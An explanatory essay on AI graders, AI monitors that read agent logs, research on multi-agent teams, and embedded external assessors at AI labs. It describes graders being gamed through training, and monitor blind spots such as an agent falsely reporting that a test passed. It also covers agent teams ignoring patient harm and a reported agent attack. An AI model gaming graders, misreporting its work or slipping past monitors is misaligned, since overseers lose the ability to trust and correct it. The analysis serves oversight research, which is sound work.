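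Work from 2026 mostly confirms these findings. Kohli found that a panel of nine graders was worth only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent graders would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time, and overall it did no better than its best member. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the graders' mistakes may have been defensible readings that most people didn't share.

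*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) extends the result to another type of AI grader, the decision model. Decision models and language models tended to err on the same items, and using a more expensive version didn't change this. The study can't establish why. The graders may have learned the same habits in training or read the rubrics too literally, or the human raters may have followed conventions that weren't in the rubric. In the last case, a clearer rubric would help more than a different grader.

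### When the score becomes the target

An AI grader can mark existing answers, but developers can also use its scores to train a model. The model then gives more answers of the kinds that score well, whether or not they are good.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, and ten of them have a fault to which the grader wrongly gives top scores. If the grader judges the other 990 correctly, it is 99% accurate and would do very well in any of the tests described above. But suppose the developer then trains the model on the 20 highest-scoring answers, which include all ten faulty ones. A fault that affected 1% of the answers now affects half of the training examples, so the next version of the model is likely to show it more often. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if the model has no information about the grader.

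Training a model on an AI grader's scores changes the answers the grader has to judge, whereas step 2 of the mere substitution argument assumes that the cases stay the same. The developer tested the grader on the old model's answers, but the new model's answers contain more of whatever the grader overrates. Drivers adapt to a speed camera's tolerance in much the same way, but that tolerance is a known number, while a grader's faults are unknown until someone looks for them.

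Models also adapt to the faults of human raters. If people prefer confident answers, a model trained on their choices will learn to sound confident. Replacing the raters may remove some of these faults. But a group of people will usually disagree about a strange answer, and some may complain to the developer. A single AI grader misses the same things every time, and because its scores cost little, the developer can afford to train for much longer.

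Training on another model's judgments sometimes works well. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already practised the task. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from about 75% to about 82%, passing their teachers' accuracy of about 79%, so they had not simply copied their teachers' mistakes. They gained most when their mistakes differed from their teacher's. However, each teacher labelled a fixed set of examples, so the experiment didn't test the process that brings out a grader's faults, in which a model produces answers, receives scores and adjusts.

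Developers can take fairly simple precautions. They can reserve some expert labels only for testing. After each round of training, they can ask people to label fresh answers from the new model, since labels on the old model's answers wouldn't show what has changed, and report mistakes separately for each kind of answer that matters. Testing the new model with the grader that trained it, or a similar one, gives much weaker evidence, because a fault that raised the score in training will raise it again in the test.

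Graders may also need retesting. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether graders specially trained for the job remain reliable when they grade models newer than the ones they learned from. An exam board has a similar problem when students begin to study from past papers, but models can change faster than students do, because a developer may release several in one year.

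All of these precautions require human labels, and the low cost of AI graders tempts developers to stop collecting them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studied agents that improve themselves using a grader's verdicts. The researchers checked the grader's code-quality scores against 54 reference scores, 15 from human experts and 39 from a model calibrated against those experts. Most of the grader's agreement with the reference scores was therefore agreement with another model. The paper calls this "a real weakness" and explains it at length. A developer who reported only the agreement rate would leave readers to assume that people had supplied all the reference scores.

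## AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Developers use graders mostly while they are still working on a model. Once the model is in use, it often works as an agent, running programs, editing files and sending messages to carry out a long task. Each session leaves a log of what the agent did and sometimes of the reasoning it wrote down. Someone should check these logs for sessions that went wrong, such as one in which an agent deleted files it was told to keep. An AI monitor is a model that reads the logs and flags what looks wrong.

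A large company's AI agents can produce far more text than its staff could ever read, so most of their logs would go unread without an AI monitor. It is therefore doubtful that a human reviewer would otherwise have read these logs, as the mere substitution argument assumes when it concludes that AI monitors leave oversight unchanged.

AI companies have begun to disclose some information about how they monitor their own agents. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions, which researchers call misalignment. The companies gave METR information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and access to their most capable internal models. In September,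 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. Alongside it, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

A monitor's accuracy is only part of what an outsider needs to know. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, and gives the example of whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. If a monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions it reads but reads only half of all sessions, it will probably catch about 45% of all bad sessions. An outsider would also want to know how many sessions people still read and how long the company keeps the logs.

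### A million sessions

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions in a month, and 100 of them are bad. Human reviewers have time to read 1% of the sessions and notice 90% of the bad ones they read. An AI monitor reads every session and catches 60% of the bad ones. It also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, which makes about 5,000 false alarms. The reviewers can then check the sessions it flags instead of a random sample.

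| | Reviewers read 1% at random | Monitor reads everything, reviewers check its alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a person reads | 10,000 | about 5,060 |
| Bad sessions among them | 1 | 60 |
| Bad sessions the reviewers recognise | about 1 | 54 |

The monitor is a worse judge than the reviewers on the same sessions, missing 40% of the bad ones while they miss 10%. Step 2 of the mere substitution argument therefore fails, but the company still finds far more bad sessions than before. To find 54 bad sessions without the monitor, the reviewers would have to read about 600,000 sessions, which would take 50,000 hours at five minutes each. Checking the monitor's alarms takes about 420 hours. The speed camera, by contrast, could match the officer's verdicts while the practice became harsher.

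The machine has the advantage of scale here, but people still have to decide which alarms matter. Only one alarm in 84 is real, and a reviewer who has just dismissed eighty false ones may be too quick to dismiss the next. Even if this cut the reviewers' success rate from 90% to 50%, they would recognise 30 bad sessions instead of one.

The second stage becomes harder to staff as the company grows. Ten million sessions would produce about 50,000 alarms, and the company would have to hire more reviewers, make the monitor less sensitive or have another model sort the alarms. Using another model is cheapest, but it may add little. Two monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.33 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of judges.

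### Missing the same thing every month

A monitor with a 60% catch rate may have a 60% chance of catching each bad session, or it may catch every bad session of some kinds and none of another. Suppose the 40 sessions it misses each month are all ones in which an agent reports that a test passed without having run it. The company will then miss 480 of these a year, and because its staff never see one, they may believe that their agents don't do this.

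The old random reading had an advantage here. The reviewers read only a small share of sessions, but they had the same chance of seeing any kind of failure, and over a year they would have found about four of these 480 false test reports. A company can keep this advantage without adding reviewers. The reviewers in the example used to read 10,000 sessions a month, and checking the alarms takes only about half of that capacity. If they spend the rest on sessions that the monitor passed, they will recognise about two of the 480 in a year. That is enough to reveal that the monitor has a blind spot, provided the reviewers treat the two reports as evidence about the monitor and don't just correct those sessions.

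The company can also plant bad sessions and count how many the monitor flags. This is faster, but people can only plant the kinds of failure they have thought of. A monitor from another developer might also help. Goel and colleagues found that AI graders favour models similar to themselves, and a monitor might overlook such models' failures for the same reason.

### Other people's words

The log of an agent editing a company's own software may contain little that is private. But people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a monitor checking a chatbot's behavior has to read what the user wrote. Even if Posner was right that a machine's reading can't in itself invade privacy, the monitor passes what it flags to a person.

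Fewer people may have a stranger read their conversations under this arrangement. In the example, reviewers who only check alarms read about 5,060 sessions instead of 10,000. But they no longer read a random sample. A monitor that looks for dangerous advice is likely to flag a nurse who asks about lethal doses and a novelist who is plotting a poisoning. With an overall false-alarm rate of 0.5%, someone with 200 sessions a year would trigger about one false alarm if they were spread evenly. The nurse might trigger one every week, and if the company suspends accounts after three alarms, she would lose hers within a month.

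The reasons for keeping and combining logs are better here than in many of the earlier cases. If an agent copies a password in one session and uses it in another, each session may look harmless, so a monitor that reads them separately will miss the theft. When reviewers discover a new kind of failure, they will want to search old logs to find out how long it has been happening. But a year of one user's combined conversations is an intimate profile of that user. A company could reduce the exposure by combining logs by agent rather than by user where that is enough, and by keeping its own coding agents' logs longer than its customers' chats. It could also bar staff from using what they find for anything except checking the AI, much as Posner wanted to restrict the use of intercepted messages to national security.

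### Freedom to ask, doubt and refuse

Replacing a human reviewer with a monitor that only returns a score from 0 to 100 removes several things the reviewer could do. If a log puzzled her, she could phone the engineer who started the session. She could tell her manager that the rule she was applying made no sense. She could also refuse to sign off a system she thought was unsafe, or resign over it.

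A company can give the monitor some of these freedoms by letting it answer "unclear" and send the session to a person, request earlier logs, comment on its own instructions, or pause an agent until someone has looked. Each option has drawbacks. In the example, a monitor that paused every session it flagged would interrupt about 5,000 harmless ones a month. The company therefore has to decide in advance when doubt justifies an interruption, which it used to leave to the reviewer's common sense.

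Even an agent that can act may not do so when it is one of many. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because others could act. The idea comes from research on bystanders in emergencies.

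### One manager and eight coders

In one task, AI agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately made these goals incompatible, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which costs an average of at least $1,445. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half the cases.

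In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent. The coders couldn't message one another, and all nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, so they missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

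Stronger models don't always make worse teams. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance getting more views against spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

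To find out what went wrong on the sepsis task, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, found that the program would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Agents that noticed a problem outside their own part of the work often ignored it, explained it away or left it to others.

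The researchers then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team disappeared once they accounted for these three behaviours. The table combines the results for all five models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
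| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

Failure to notice the harm was only part of the problem. Adjusting for testing and discovery reduced the single agent's advantage from 24.1 points to 16.8, and also adjusting for attempts to fix the harm reduced it to 3.9. Over half of the gap was therefore linked to whether anyone tried to fix the harm.

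This evidence depends on an AI monitor, a Claude model that read the logs of other Claude models. The researchers told it how each run had ended, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation from the transcript. The explanation also fits the news task less well. Teams showed the same habits there, but the habits consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

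### Which remedies worked

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file, including those written by other coders. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote the safety document, a statement of what the whole system had to achieve. The document barely affected how often agents tested the program or discovered harm, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it simply made the agents more cautious.

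Using a lead and a document together was the most reliable remedy. It brought the sepsis results back to about the level of a single agent with every model. On the news task, it came within a few points of that level with every model except Opus 4.6, which still trailed by 8. A lead without a document helped less consistently. The group chat helped some of the stronger models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

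Reviewing other agents' work did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were specialists, the other coders or the manager. Instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system didn't change this. On the sepsis task, telling every coder to take responsibility for safety didn't help either, nor did making them all report concerns to the manager.

These results are discouraging for companies that plan to make agents safe by adding a monitor. A reviewer agent is a kind of monitor, and in these teams it achieved less than an agent with the authority to fix what it found. The teams were building software rather than reading logs, so the results may not carry over directly. But they are a reason to ask what a monitor, or the person who receives its alarms, is allowed to do about a bad session.

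Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for shady clients such as a company that wanted to get around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones. The difference between teams and single agents was mostly smaller with other models. The researchers tested only Claude models, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

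The study's measure also treats the single agent's choice as the right one. A program that treated all 100 patients would get a perfect safety score, but it would cost $4,000 per patient, and a hospital might not want that. So the study shows that responsibility can disappear when several agents share a job, but not how many patients they should have treated.

### Who oversees the monitor

Companies design their own monitors, choose what counts as an alarm and decide whether to tell anyone, so someone else has to check whether they do this well. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, one of these evaluators, argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally. It cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that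 happened much earlier in development than such testing.

After that attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in outsiders. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

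Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings. But it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report. These categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. Anthropic decides what falls into them, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

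OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and said they would evaluate its monitoring systems as well as its models and safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look for models that try to undermine the controls on them and examine whether anyone could detect this in the models' written reasoning. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work.

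Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms for its own six-week project, which was due to start in early December:

- Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected safety tests and many transcripts from training and testing.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.
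- OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce.
- OpenAI can ask for the removal of non-public information from the report, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models.
- An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit if Apollo is right about where the worst risks arise. Transluce could find that a test fails badly on an unreleased model and be unable to tell the public, although the board's committee would know. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that access would be comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable."

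In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

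Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible when publication would help an attacker. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a monitor doesn't cover some of the company's agents, since the public might want to know that before the company has fixed it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an auditor with such ties might have to step aside.

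Authority is the most important point. A bank can't tell its regulator to leave. METR's staff have the knowledge that the safety lead had in the agent experiments, but no power to change anything. Publicity gives them some influence. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support assessors' funding, access and independence.

Publicity works only if readers can judge the evidence, which was at issue in a dispute between Anthropic and a House of Commons committee. METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had required cuts to the report, and the committee asked for the full version. On December 4, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the missing details could help competitors.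 She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that keeping details from competitors was no reason to withhold the report from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Assessors could publish some useful facts about monitors without revealing trade secrets. A team of six can't read a million sessions, but it can plant fifty bad ones and count how many the monitor flags, or read a few thousand that the monitor passed. It can also list the agents that no monitor covers. To do any of this, assessors need permission to choose the sessions themselves, because a company that picks the sample can leave out sessions its monitor handles badly.
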